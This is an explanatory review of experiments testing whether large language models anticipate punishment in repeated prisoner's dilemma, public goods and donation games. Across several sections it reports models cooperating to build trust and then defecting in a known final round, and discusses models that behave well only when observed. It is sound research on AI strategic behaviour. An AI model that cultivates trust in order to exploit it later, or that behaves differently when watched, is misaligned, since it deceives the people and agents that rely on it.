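# Whether large language models anticipate punishment for actions they have not yet taken

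## What anticipating a punishment means and how it would show in behaviour

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage. Developers train them first on very large collections of writing, then on examples and feedback that make them better at following instructions and solving problems. Companies increasingly use them as agents that negotiate, buy goods and deal with other agents on someone's behalf.

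An agent in that position can often gain by breaking an agreement or exploiting a partner, and the partner or an authority can often punish it for doing so. A punishment, or sanction, is a loss that someone imposes on an agent because of what it did. People who expect a punishment often hold back without having been punished first. Researchers have begun to ask whether language models do the same, and most of their experiments use games that economists have long run with human subjects.

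### The prisoner's dilemma and the threat of retaliation

The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 points and the cooperator receives 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, with 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each receives 1 point instead of the 3 they would have received by both cooperating.

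If the players meet only once, neither can retaliate. In a repeated game, the same players meet for several rounds and can base each move on earlier ones. The experimenter either announces the number of rounds or leaves it to chance, with a fixed continuation probability, δ, that another round follows each one. At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average.

Repetition allows threats, and the harshest simple one is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates can expect

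3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

points. A player who defects from the start collects 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round that takes place:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is worthwhile when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which holds when δ is at least 0.5.

| Continuation probability δ | Cooperating for ever | Defecting from the start |
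|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7.33 |

A player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the expected number of later rounds is exactly one, so the expected loss equals the gain.

That threshold assumes a player who is certain of facing grim trigger. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also give a stricter condition for a player who thinks it equally likely that the partner will always defect. Such a player risks getting 0 in the first round, which raises the threshold to 0.6 with the payoffs above. The threshold is higher still, at two thirds, against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, because a player can repeatedly defect and then regain the partner's cooperation by cooperating.

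Human subjects respond to the threshold, but only loosely. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round where δ was high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, compared with 14% where it was too low.

### Why a threat that works is never seen

Anticipating a punishment means foreseeing it and weighing it before acting. Suppose two players both follow grim trigger at δ = 0.7. They cooperate in every round because the threat of retaliation is enough. Game theorists call this retaliation off-path because it never occurs in play. Two players who would cooperate under any circumstances make the same moves, so a tally of cooperative moves, however long, cannot show that either player anticipated a punishment.

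Researchers can reveal whether a player would punish defection by pitting it against a scripted opponent that defects, asking it for a complete plan covering every contingency, or adding noise so that some cooperative moves look like defections and set off retaliation. These methods don't show whether the same player holds back from defecting for fear of punishment, and at least three other explanations can account for that restraint.

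One is reactive adjustment, in which a player changes its behaviour only after suffering or observing a punishment. A model that defects in round one, loses points in round two and cooperates from round three onwards has responded to the loss and need not have foreseen it.

Another possible explanation is general cooperativeness or obedience. Developers train models to be helpful and considerate, and a model may carry that disposition into a game whether or not anyone can retaliate. It may also treat a rule with a fine attached as an instruction. This disposition varies widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on a set of games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5%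 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. All the models faced the same incentives, so the threat of retaliation alone cannot explain such a wide range.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is pattern-matching, in which a model gives the response that usually accompanies a familiar kind of text without working out the consequences in the case at hand. Many textbooks, lecture notes and essays cover the prisoner's dilemma and its standard solutions, so a model could look like a careful strategist by repeating their conclusions.

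Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, measured the gap between recalling a game's solution and calculating one. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that handled named textbook games well, on tables of random payoffs with no name or story attached. The best of its four attempts at each table came close to the correct solution in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Simply picking the option with the best worst case succeeded in 72% of the two-option games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the model's two-option result from 34% to 10%.

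The games were zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss and there was no cooperation to protect. A 9-billion-parameter model is also a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. Further training on small solved games raised success on the five-option tables to 61%, so the deficit could shrink. The experiment still shows that a good score on a famous game is weak evidence of calculation.

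A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while reasoning, before it answers. Researchers disagree about how faithfully this text reflects what produced the answer, so it may not be reliable evidence of whether the model anticipated punishment.

### Deterrence before the act and reaction after it

Reactive adjustment is the easiest of the three rivals to isolate, and economists have done so with people. They usually use the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. In a typical four-player version, each token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so a contributed token earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Each player therefore does best by free-riding, which means taking a share of the pool while contributing little or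 nothing.

*Deterrence or Punishment?* (August 2026), an experiment with human subjects, compared a repeated public goods game without punishment with three versions that added fines. The three versions paired a low probability of detection with a high fine, a medium probability with a medium fine, and a high probability with a low fine. The expected sanction, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of incurring it, was the same in all three. All three versions increased cooperation, and the medium combination increased it most. The effect came mainly from deterrence before the act and much less from the experience of paying a fine.

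Those two effects can be measured separately. A subject who has neither paid a fine nor seen anyone else pay one can respond only to the prospect of a fine. If such subjects contribute more than subjects in the game without punishment, the difference measures deterrence. The change in a subject's contributions after a fine measures the effect of having been punished. Varying the probability of detection also helps, because few free-riders are fined when detection is unlikely, so a scheme that worked only through experience would have little effect.

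The same results are a reason not to define anticipation too strictly. The human subjects responded to the prospect of a fine, but they did not simply multiply penalty by probability, which would have led them to treat the three schemes alike. It would be odd to require that calculation of a language model before saying that it anticipates punishment.

In Fudenberg and Pathak's *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (2009), subjects could pay to take tokens away from other group members. In one condition, nobody learned of their own losses until ten rounds were over, so they could not react to them during those rounds. Contributions in that condition averaged 60 to 65% of what subjects had, against 35 to 45% when subjects learned of their losses after every round. One of the four sessions with hidden losses looked much like the sessions with visible ones, so the safer conclusion is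 that hiding punishment did not weaken cooperation. Generosity could still explain the contributions, since this experiment, unlike the August 2026 one, had no condition without punishment.

A threat still has to be credible to change behaviour. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) reports a public goods experiment in which sanctions failed to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely.

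### Four signs of anticipation

The most direct sign that a language model anticipates punishment would be a change in its first move of a game when punishment becomes possible. If the model has no earlier games in its context, it cannot be reacting to earlier play. A fixed disposition to cooperate would not explain the change either, because it would operate equally with and without the threat. Obedience could still explain it, because a prompt that mentions a penalty also shows which act the experimenter disapproves of.

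Pattern-matching can produce the same change, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of prompt. Some prompts announced a fixed number of rounds, and others stated the probability that the game would continue. A continuation probability of zero describes the same game as a single announced round, but the models cooperated 33% of the time when given the zero probability and 16% when told there was one round. Human subjects cooperated 9% and 10% of the time, respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, cooperated every time when given the zero probability and 37.5% of the time when told there was one round. Mentioning the possibility of future rounds seems to have been enough to increase cooperation, even when the stated probability was zero. A useful control is therefore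 to keep the language of punishment in the prompt while specifying that the punishment would have no effect.

A switch from defection to cooperation near the calculated threshold would be stronger evidence, because general cooperativeness would not explain it. Zheng and colleagues used payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, which put the grim-trigger threshold at about 0.54, between two of the continuation probabilities (δ) in their experiment. Human cooperation rose from 27% at δ = 0.5 to 38% at δ = 0.75, while the average for the six models stayed at 38%. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 48% to 37%, contrary to the prediction, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in fewer than 10% of rounds at both values. These results do not show that the models were calculating, but two values of δ are a coarse test, and a player unsure of its partner's strategy might reasonably change its behaviour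 gradually.

Even if a model switches at the right threshold, two other explanations remain. Players can find the threshold by trial and error over many games, as people partly do. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, first-round cooperation differed between favourable and unfavourable games by 17 percentage points in subjects' first game and by 35 points by their seventh. A model could also recall that the threshold for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is one half. Changing the payoffs tests for recall. If mutual cooperation earns 4 points instead of 3, the threshold falls to 0.25, and a model that has worked out the consequences should switch there instead.

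Another sign of anticipation is that a model holds back only when others can see and punish the act. But visibility and the possibility of punishment usually occur together, and a model that has learned to behave well under observation will hold back whenever someone is watching, even if the observer can't punish it. Words such as "audit" and "monitoring" also tend to occur in texts about compliance, so the model may be matching a pattern from those texts. Over several rounds, a model may also learn that hidden acts go unpunished, in which case it is reacting to earlier outcomes.

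Separating these possibilities requires at least three conditions: one where the act is hidden, one where others can see it but not punish it, and one where they can do both. A model that anticipates punishment and cares about nothing else should hold back only when punishment is possible. Varying the stakes provides another check. A 10-point fine with a 20% chance of detection means an average loss of 2 points, so such a model should hold back when the act gains it 1 point but not when it gains 3. A model that was simply obeying would act the same way in both cases.

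The remaining sign is that players show less restraint in a round they know is the last. Nobody can retaliate afterwards, so cooperation that depended on the threat of retaliation should disappear. In theory, it should disappear much earlier. Backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, implies that if both players will defect in the last round of a ten-round game, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. People rarely reason that far back, and tend to cooperate for much of the game and stop near the end.

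Affonso found the same pattern, in an extreme form, in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its cooperation rate began at 87% and stayed above 54% through round nine, then fell to zero in round ten. Reactive adjustment is a poor explanation for such an abrupt fall, since the main change was the number of rounds left. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, which suggests a disposition to cooperate that does not depend on retaliation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, so its rate had little room to fall at the end.

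Gemini's collapse is compatible with foresight, but a model that had learned the standard advice to defect in the last round of a game with a known end would behave the same way. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters to guard against recall, but kept the textbook payoffs and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. A stronger test would change the payoffs so that defecting in the last round is no longer the better choice, and check whether the model still defects.

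## Cooperation when the chance of another round changes

A known last round removes the threat of retaliation all at once, but experimenters can also weaken it gradually. They tell players how likely the game is to end after each round, vary that probability across games, and compare how often players cooperate. A player who cooperates for fear of retaliation should defect more often as the probability rises, and the payoffs determine roughly at what probability the change should occur.

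### Seven tournaments with a random ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 31,949 moves. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was about ten, four or 1.3 rounds.

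Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of two language models and ten scripted strategies, for a total of 24 players. The scripts included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a player that moved at random, and a program that inferred which simple strategy it was facing and chose the best reply. Every player met every other player. These tournaments had five phases, and between phases, strategies that scored well gained copies while those that scored poorly lost them.

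Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, one with a 10% chance of ending and the other with 25%. Three more used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with chances of 10%, 25% and 75% respectively. Another repeated the 10% condition with the newer pair and put a random player back into every phase. The last, also at 10%, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the scripts. All five models are small and inexpensive, and none is newer than 2025.

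Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the chance that the match would end, the history of the current match and an instruction to maximise its total score. It then wrote a short rationale and chose C or D. It had no memory of earlier matches.

The table shows the newer pair's cooperation rates alongside the points a player could expect against grim trigger. The expected points are calculated without the 30-round cap on matches, which would change them little.

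| Chance of ending | δ | Points from cooperating for ever | Points from defecting from the start | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the tournaments with a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, the chance of another round (90% or 75%) was above the thresholds for grim trigger (50%) and tit-for-tat (two thirds). In the 75% tournament it was only 25%, so by this calculation the models should have changed their behaviour only there. Gemini did shift towards defection in that tournament, defecting almost every time, and grew from two copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it had in the other tournaments and was extinct by the third phase.

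Reacting to a partner's earlier moves cannot explain the collapse in Gemini's cooperation. When matches last 1.3 rounds on average, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the partner has done anything. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves overall, so it can have cooperated in at most about 3% of its opening moves. A fixed disposition to cooperate cannot explain Gemini's behavior either, though it is the obvious explanation for GPT-4o mini's.

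The evidence that Gemini calculated anything is weaker. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested no chance of ending between 25% and 75% and never changed the payoffs, so the results fit any switching point in that range. They also fit a rule of thumb such as "defect if the game is probably about to end". Raising the reward for mutual cooperation to 4.5 points would distinguish calculation from this rule, because it lowers the grim-trigger threshold to a 0.125 chance of another round. A model that worked out the consequences would then cooperate with a likely retaliator even at a 75% chance of ending.

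### The smaller shift from 10% to 25%

Gemini 2.5 Flash also cooperated less at 25% than at 10%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell further, from 63% to 47%. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely changed, from 81% to 80%. At 25%, cooperating with a retaliator still earns more than defecting, but by a smaller margin, so a player unsure of its partner might reasonably become more cautious. If the partner either follows grim trigger or always defects, opening with cooperation at 10% gains 16 points against grim trigger and loses 1 against a constant defector, so it is worthwhile if at least one partner in 17 follows grim trigger. At 25%, the gain is only 4 points, and at least one partner in five must follow grim trigger. Half of the scripts in these tournaments opened with cooperation and retaliated against defection, though the models did not know which scripts they would face.

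The opponents also differed between the tournaments. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, the random player and a script that alternated between cooperation and defection had both died out by the final phase. In the 25% tournament, they survived to the end. A model that answers defection with defection would therefore cooperate less in the 25% tournament even if the chance of ending were the same in both.

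To look past such differences, Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. When the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of cooperating after a partner had betrayed it fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 15.5% to 18.5%, and its rate of cooperating after it had exploited a partner rose from 33% to 56%. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret Gemini as a rational player that becomes more ruthless as the expected future shortens, but find GPT-4o mini's behavior puzzling.

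Gemini's change is too small to support that reading. It made roughly 865 moves in the 25% tournament, and only some of them followed a betrayal, so the 1.7% probably represents one or two moves. Its rate of returning to cooperation also varied more between tournaments with the same chance of ending. The rate was 11.0% and 9.1% in the other two 10% tournaments, and GPT-4o mini's ranged from 15.5% to 47.3% across all three. The mix of opponents evidently affected forgiveness more than the increase from 10% to 25% did.

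Forgiveness measures how a model punishes others. Whether it anticipates being punished should show in how it treats a partner who has just cooperated with it, when defecting would bring a quick gain. After a round of mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated again 99.2% of the time at 10% and 98.1% at 25%. Expected payoffs favour cooperation in both conditions, so a nearly constant rate fits anticipated punishment better than a steady decline would. But GPT-4o mini's rates were 99.2% and 99.5%, and a habit of answering cooperation with cooperation would produce the same numbers. At 75%, Gemini's rate was zero, but it cooperated so rarely that this figure is based on a handful of rounds.

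Gemini sometimes provoked grim trigger, the harshest punisher in the field. In 20 matches against it with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 70% of its moves and averaged 21.9 points. Unbroken cooperation would have earned nearly 29 points in matches of average length. Gemini could not recognise grim trigger before defecting, but a cautious player would have allowed for the possibility of facing it.

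### What the models wrote about the horizon

Payne and Alloui-Cros also examined the written rationales for the same decisions. They drew a random tenth of the rationales, about 3,200, and had two language models label whether each one mentioned the time horizon. The labellers agreed on 84% of the sample.

Gemini models mentioned the horizon in 65% of rationales at a 10% chance of ending, 55% at 25% and 99% at 75%. For OpenAI's models the figures were 58%, 43% and 30%, although the last comes from only ten rationales. Gemini's attention to the horizon thus peaked exactly where its behaviour changed. (The paper also gives overall rates of 95% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI, but its own breakdown by tournament adds up to about 70% and 58%.)

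Some rationales explicitly describe anticipated punishment. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, a Gemini model and its partner had both cooperated for six rounds, and the partner had not yet punished the model. The model wrote that defecting would earn 5 points once, but that the partner would probably retaliate and both would then drop from 3 points a round to 1. It correctly estimated that four rounds remained on average, and it cooperated.

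In other rationales, models drew the wrong conclusion from the same chance of ending. Facing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that had defected twice, a Gemini model wrote that a 25% chance of ending was a reason to put short-term points first. Given the payoffs, that horizon was a reason to cooperate with an opponent that retaliates. At 25%, Gemini models cooperated 62.5% of the time when their rationales mentioned the horizon and 81.6% when they did not. Mentioning the horizon may not have caused the defections, since a model already inclined to defect may cite the possible ending as a justification.

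In the labelled sample from the 75% tournament, Gemini cooperated only once after mentioning the horizon. It had written that the match would last four rounds on average, but the correct average is 1.33; four would be right for a 25% chance of ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this error led Gemini to cooperate, and that the written reasoning therefore shapes the move. This is plausible, but the same rationale goes on to recommend tit-for-tat for being nice, retaliatory and forgiving, which is the standard textbook account of that strategy. Gemini could have started to reproduce that account and supplied a number to suit it. Researchers could test this by correcting the number in the rationale, letting the model continue from there and seeing whether its move changes.

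Their broader argument against memorisation is that no published text covers matches with rival language models, random players and random endings, and that models trained on the same literature played very differently. The novelty of the matches rules out recall of a whole game, but a model could still recall a general rule about short futures and apply it to any opponent. The different styles of play do not settle the matter either, because training by different developers may lead one model to apply the literature's lesson about defecting in short games and another to apply its lesson about building trust.

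### A random ending compared with a known one

In theory, random and known endings affect cooperation differently even when the games have the same average length, because backward induction requires a known last round. The economist Pedro Dal Bó tested this with students in 2005, and Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six language models in June 2025.

The prompt followed the original instructions closely. It described the model as an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, earning a dollar for every 200 points, and labelled the moves with neutral letters. In the random-ending games, a roll of a four-sided die decided whether a pair played again. Each session had 24 players, four from each model, and a second session ran the conditions in reverse order.

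| Expected rounds | People, known ending | People, random ending | Models, known ending | Models, random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

In games with an expected length of two or four rounds, a random ending raised human cooperation by 17 and 16 percentage points, respectively. The models' increases were similar, at 17 and 14 points. The prospect of retaliation cannot have been the main cause of the models' increases, because they showed the same 17-point gap in single-round games, where nobody can retaliate.

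Most of the gap in cooperation between games with random and known endings came from Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated at least 98% of the time in every random-ending condition and between 25% and 38% in the games of known length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated about 65% of the time with a random ending and between 25% and 41% with a known one. In the four-round games, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more when they knew the game's length.

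DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the expected pattern. With a random ending, its cooperation rate was 3% when another round was impossible and 23% when δ was 0.5. The rate then fell to 14% when δ was 0.75, even though the incentive to cooperate is greater there. Each model made only 32 choices in each single-round condition, so modest differences for one model are weak evidence.

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated little, but they may still have foreseen retaliation and defected because they expected their partners to defect regardless. Mutual defection is also a stable outcome of a repeated game, since a player with that expectation has no cooperation to lose.

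### The last of ten rounds

In April 2026, Affonso tested several stronger systems in ten-round games, and all were told when the game would end. Gemini 3 Pro and at least one other system stopped cooperating in the last round.

| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
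| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |

People typically still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games, so the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 came closer to the theoretical prediction than people do. Cooperation hardly changed in most of the Claude models, but it roughly halved in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Each of these seven models played only once against each scripted opponent in each game, so the samples are small, but chance cannot plausibly explain the largest falls. In its 61 games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 33 times in round nine and never in round ten.

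Models can keep cooperating through the last round of a game if they don't know it is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) used the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs, but its prompts gave only the current round number, not how many rounds would follow. Average cooperation among seven models stayed between 89% and 95% through the fifteenth and final round. The comparison with Affonso is rough because players in this game could also exchange promises, but it suggests that cooperation depends on whether models know when the game will end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first scored this cooperation as a failure of backward induction, but later corrected the mistake.

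Smaller models may respond to the type of ending without reacting to the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed more when the game was open-ended but did not defect in the last round when the end was known.

Affonso explains the Gemini pattern by proposing that the models build a reputation for cooperation and then exploit it when it has no further use. Their written reasoning often mentions trust and reputation up to round nine, then shifts to strategy and defection in round ten. This is a form of foresight, but the models may be anticipating the benefit of being trusted rather than punishment.

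### Losing a reward and escaping a punishment

The same ambiguity affects every experiment that varies how long the game is likely to last. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner retaliates by no longer cooperating. The defector then loses 2 points a round, which can be described as a punishment for defecting or as the end of a reward for cooperating. Either way, the expected total loss is 18 points if the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, 6 points at 25%, and two thirds of a point at 75%. Because a shorter future shrinks both equally, a model that cooperates to keep earning points will behave just like one that cooperates to avoid retaliation.

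An experimenter can more easily separate the number of rounds left from the chance that anyone will act on a defection. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game. In each round, one agent decided whether to accept a loss that gave another agent a larger gain. No two agents met twice, so the recipient could never return the favor or retaliate directly. In some games, the recipient could post a public message about the donor, which the donor's later partners would read.

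The four models that the paper classes as reasoning models never donated when the game had no fixed end and no gossip. With gossip, their donation rates rose to 69% for Qwen3-235B, 73% for Kimi K2, 98% for o4-mini and 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. When the number of rounds was fixed and known, these models mostly refused to donate even with gossip.

This is better evidence of foresight than the tournaments provide. The models cooperated when they had both a long future and gossip, as theory predicts. Neither was enough alone, even though gossip carries praise and disapproval. DeepSeek-V3.1 donated every time in the open-ended games with gossip, so no agent had done anything to deserve punishment, and the model cannot have learned from being punished. Some models without the "reasoning" label behaved similarly, including Llama 4 Maverick, which went from 0% to 94%.

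Gossip can still increase or reduce the donations a model receives, and the experiment does not show whether the models responded to the prospect of gaining donations or of losing them. A researcher could test this by keeping the chance of another round fixed and allowing the partner only a bonus for cooperation in one condition and only an equal fine for defection in another.

Results differ on whether a higher chance of another round increases cooperation. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally increased with the weight that agents placed on future points, which plays the same mathematical role as a higher chance of continuing. But *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of arrangements for sustaining cooperation, found that its reputation systems tended to work better when another round was less likely.

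In all of these results, the model may be recognising a familiar text rather than anticipating punishment. The "shadow of the future" is a stock phrase in the study of cooperation and appears in the title of Dal Bó's 2005 paper. Even without the phrase, a model can identify the textbook case, and its lesson that long games favour cooperation, from a stated chance of another round, a repeated partner and a choice between C and D.

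Some prompts leave the model even less to infer. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tells the model that there is a 99% chance of another round, that its current move may influence its partner's later decisions, and that it should therefore maximise its long-run total. Cooperation after such a prompt might reflect foresight, but the prompt already supplies much of the reasoning.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, shows that sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires a player to forecast how the partner's later moves depend on its own. A player who predicts only the partner's next move will always defect, since defection is the best reply to either move. In Kang's simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, the model could sustain cooperation when a procedure made it infer the partner's strategy and compare plans over later rounds,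 but not when the procedure was limited to the next move. Because the procedure supplied the planning, the result does not establish that the model plans this way without it.

A direct test of whether a model is responding to a familiar setting would keep the expected game long but stop the partner from reacting to the model's choices. Suppose the prompt states, truthfully, that the partner will cooperate in every round whatever the model does, and that the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round. Defecting throughout then earns an expected 50 points, and cooperating throughout earns 30. A model that had cooperated only because of how the partner would respond should now defect. If it keeps cooperating at the same rate, either the familiar setting or a general disposition to cooperate explains its behavior.

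## Whether models' strategies would make defection unprofitable

If two players always cooperate, an observer can't tell from their moves how either would have responded to a defection. In game theory, a player's strategy specifies a move for every possible history of play, including histories that never occur. Anyone who knows the whole strategy can therefore work out how the player would respond to a defection and what the defector would earn.

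In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) elicited such plans from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. Pal and colleagues presented each history to the model directly, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros had estimated responses from the histories that came up in their tournaments.

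### A response to every history

The prompt described the model as interacting with another agent over several rounds. It labelled the two moves L and R, gave the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and defined the final reward as the total number of points. It did not mention prisoners, cooperation or defection.

Some prompts asked for the opening move. Others described the previous round, which could have ended in mutual cooperation, in mutual defection, or with either player defecting while the other cooperated. Pal and colleagues asked for each of these five decisions 50 times and accepted only single-letter answers. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

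| Model | Opening move | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger, and Claude's matched Forgiver, which defects only if the partner exploited it in the previous round. Gemini's were close to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 points and changes one that earned 0 or 1. GPT-5's were between that strategy and Forgiver, and Llama's resembled a generous tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after the partner defects.

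### What a defector would earn

A partner that defects against Forgiver in the first round collects 5 points instead of 3. Forgiver defects in round two, and the partner's best reply is to defect again, which earns 1 point rather than 0. Because both players defected in round two, Forgiver cooperates in round three, and the partner can exploit it again.

Over each such pair of rounds, the defector expects 5 + δ points, where δ is the chance that the second round takes place. A cooperator expects 3 + 3δ. Defecting therefore gains 2 − 2δ, which is positive whenever δ is below 1. The punishment would exactly cancel the gain if the second round were certain, but the game may end before then.

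| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperating with either strategy | Always defecting against Forgiver | Always defecting against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 301.0 | 104 |
| 10% | 30 | 31.1 | 14 |
| 50% | 6 | 7.3 | 6 |

Forgiver still removes most of the gain from defecting. With a 1% chance of the game ending, a defector would earn 500 points against a partner who never retaliated, 200 more than by cooperating. Against Forgiver, the advantage is about 1 point.

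Pal and colleagues judged the strategies by a stricter standard, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They paired each model's strategy with a copy of itself and checked whether any other strategy would earn more against it. All five models' strategies met this standard when the game never ended, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's did when the game had a 1% chance of ending.

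Like Claude, GPT-5 failed because it always cooperated again after mutual defection, so a constant defector would earn the same 301 points. Gemini failed because Claude's more trusting strategy scored slightly better against it than a second copy of Gemini did. Gemini opened with defection in 9 of 50 trials, so two copies of it sometimes started badly and averaged 2.96 points a round, while Claude's strategy averaged 2.98 against it. Constant defection would earn only about 2.2 points a round against Gemini, so it would not be profitable. Passing the test does not guarantee deterrence, since two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

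The results also depend on how much history the prompt includes. When Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds instead of one, Claude answered a first defection with two rounds of defection if the partner kept defecting. A constant defector would then earn 7 points every three rounds (5, 1 and 1), while a cooperator would earn 9. With this longer history, the strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were equilibria in a practically endless game, but those of Gemini and Llama were not.

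### Changes in the horizon and the temptation

Pal and colleagues tested whether models punish defection more harshly when it is more tempting and when the game is likely to be shorter, as a model would if its punishments were designed to deter.

They first replaced "several rounds" in the prompt with a stated chance that the game would end after each round, set at 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation at all four values, though only just at 50%, so a model had no need to stop cooperating. Claude gave the same answers at every value. GPT-5 became less forgiving, mainly at 50%, where it cooperated after mutual defection in 32 trials instead of 50. Gemini cooperated less often in its opening move, in 49 trials at 1% and in either 10 or 23 at 50% (two of the paper's tables disagree). Llama switched from its generous strategy to grim trigger as soon as the prompt stated any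 chance of ending, and barely varied after that.

Seven of the resulting 20 strategies were equilibria, four from Llama and three from GPT-4o. The newer GPT-5 produced none. These counts are a poor way to rank the models' foresight, because grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four values, so a model that used it out of habit would get a perfect score.

In the payoff experiment, Pal and colleagues raised x, the number of points each player earned for mutual defection, from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and switching from cooperation to defection always gained a player x, whatever the partner did. Against Forgiver, a defector gains x at once and loses 10 − x in the next round if the game continues, so one round of punishment no longer makes defection unprofitable once x passes 5. At x = 9, a constant defector would average about 14 points a round, compared with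 10 for a cooperator.

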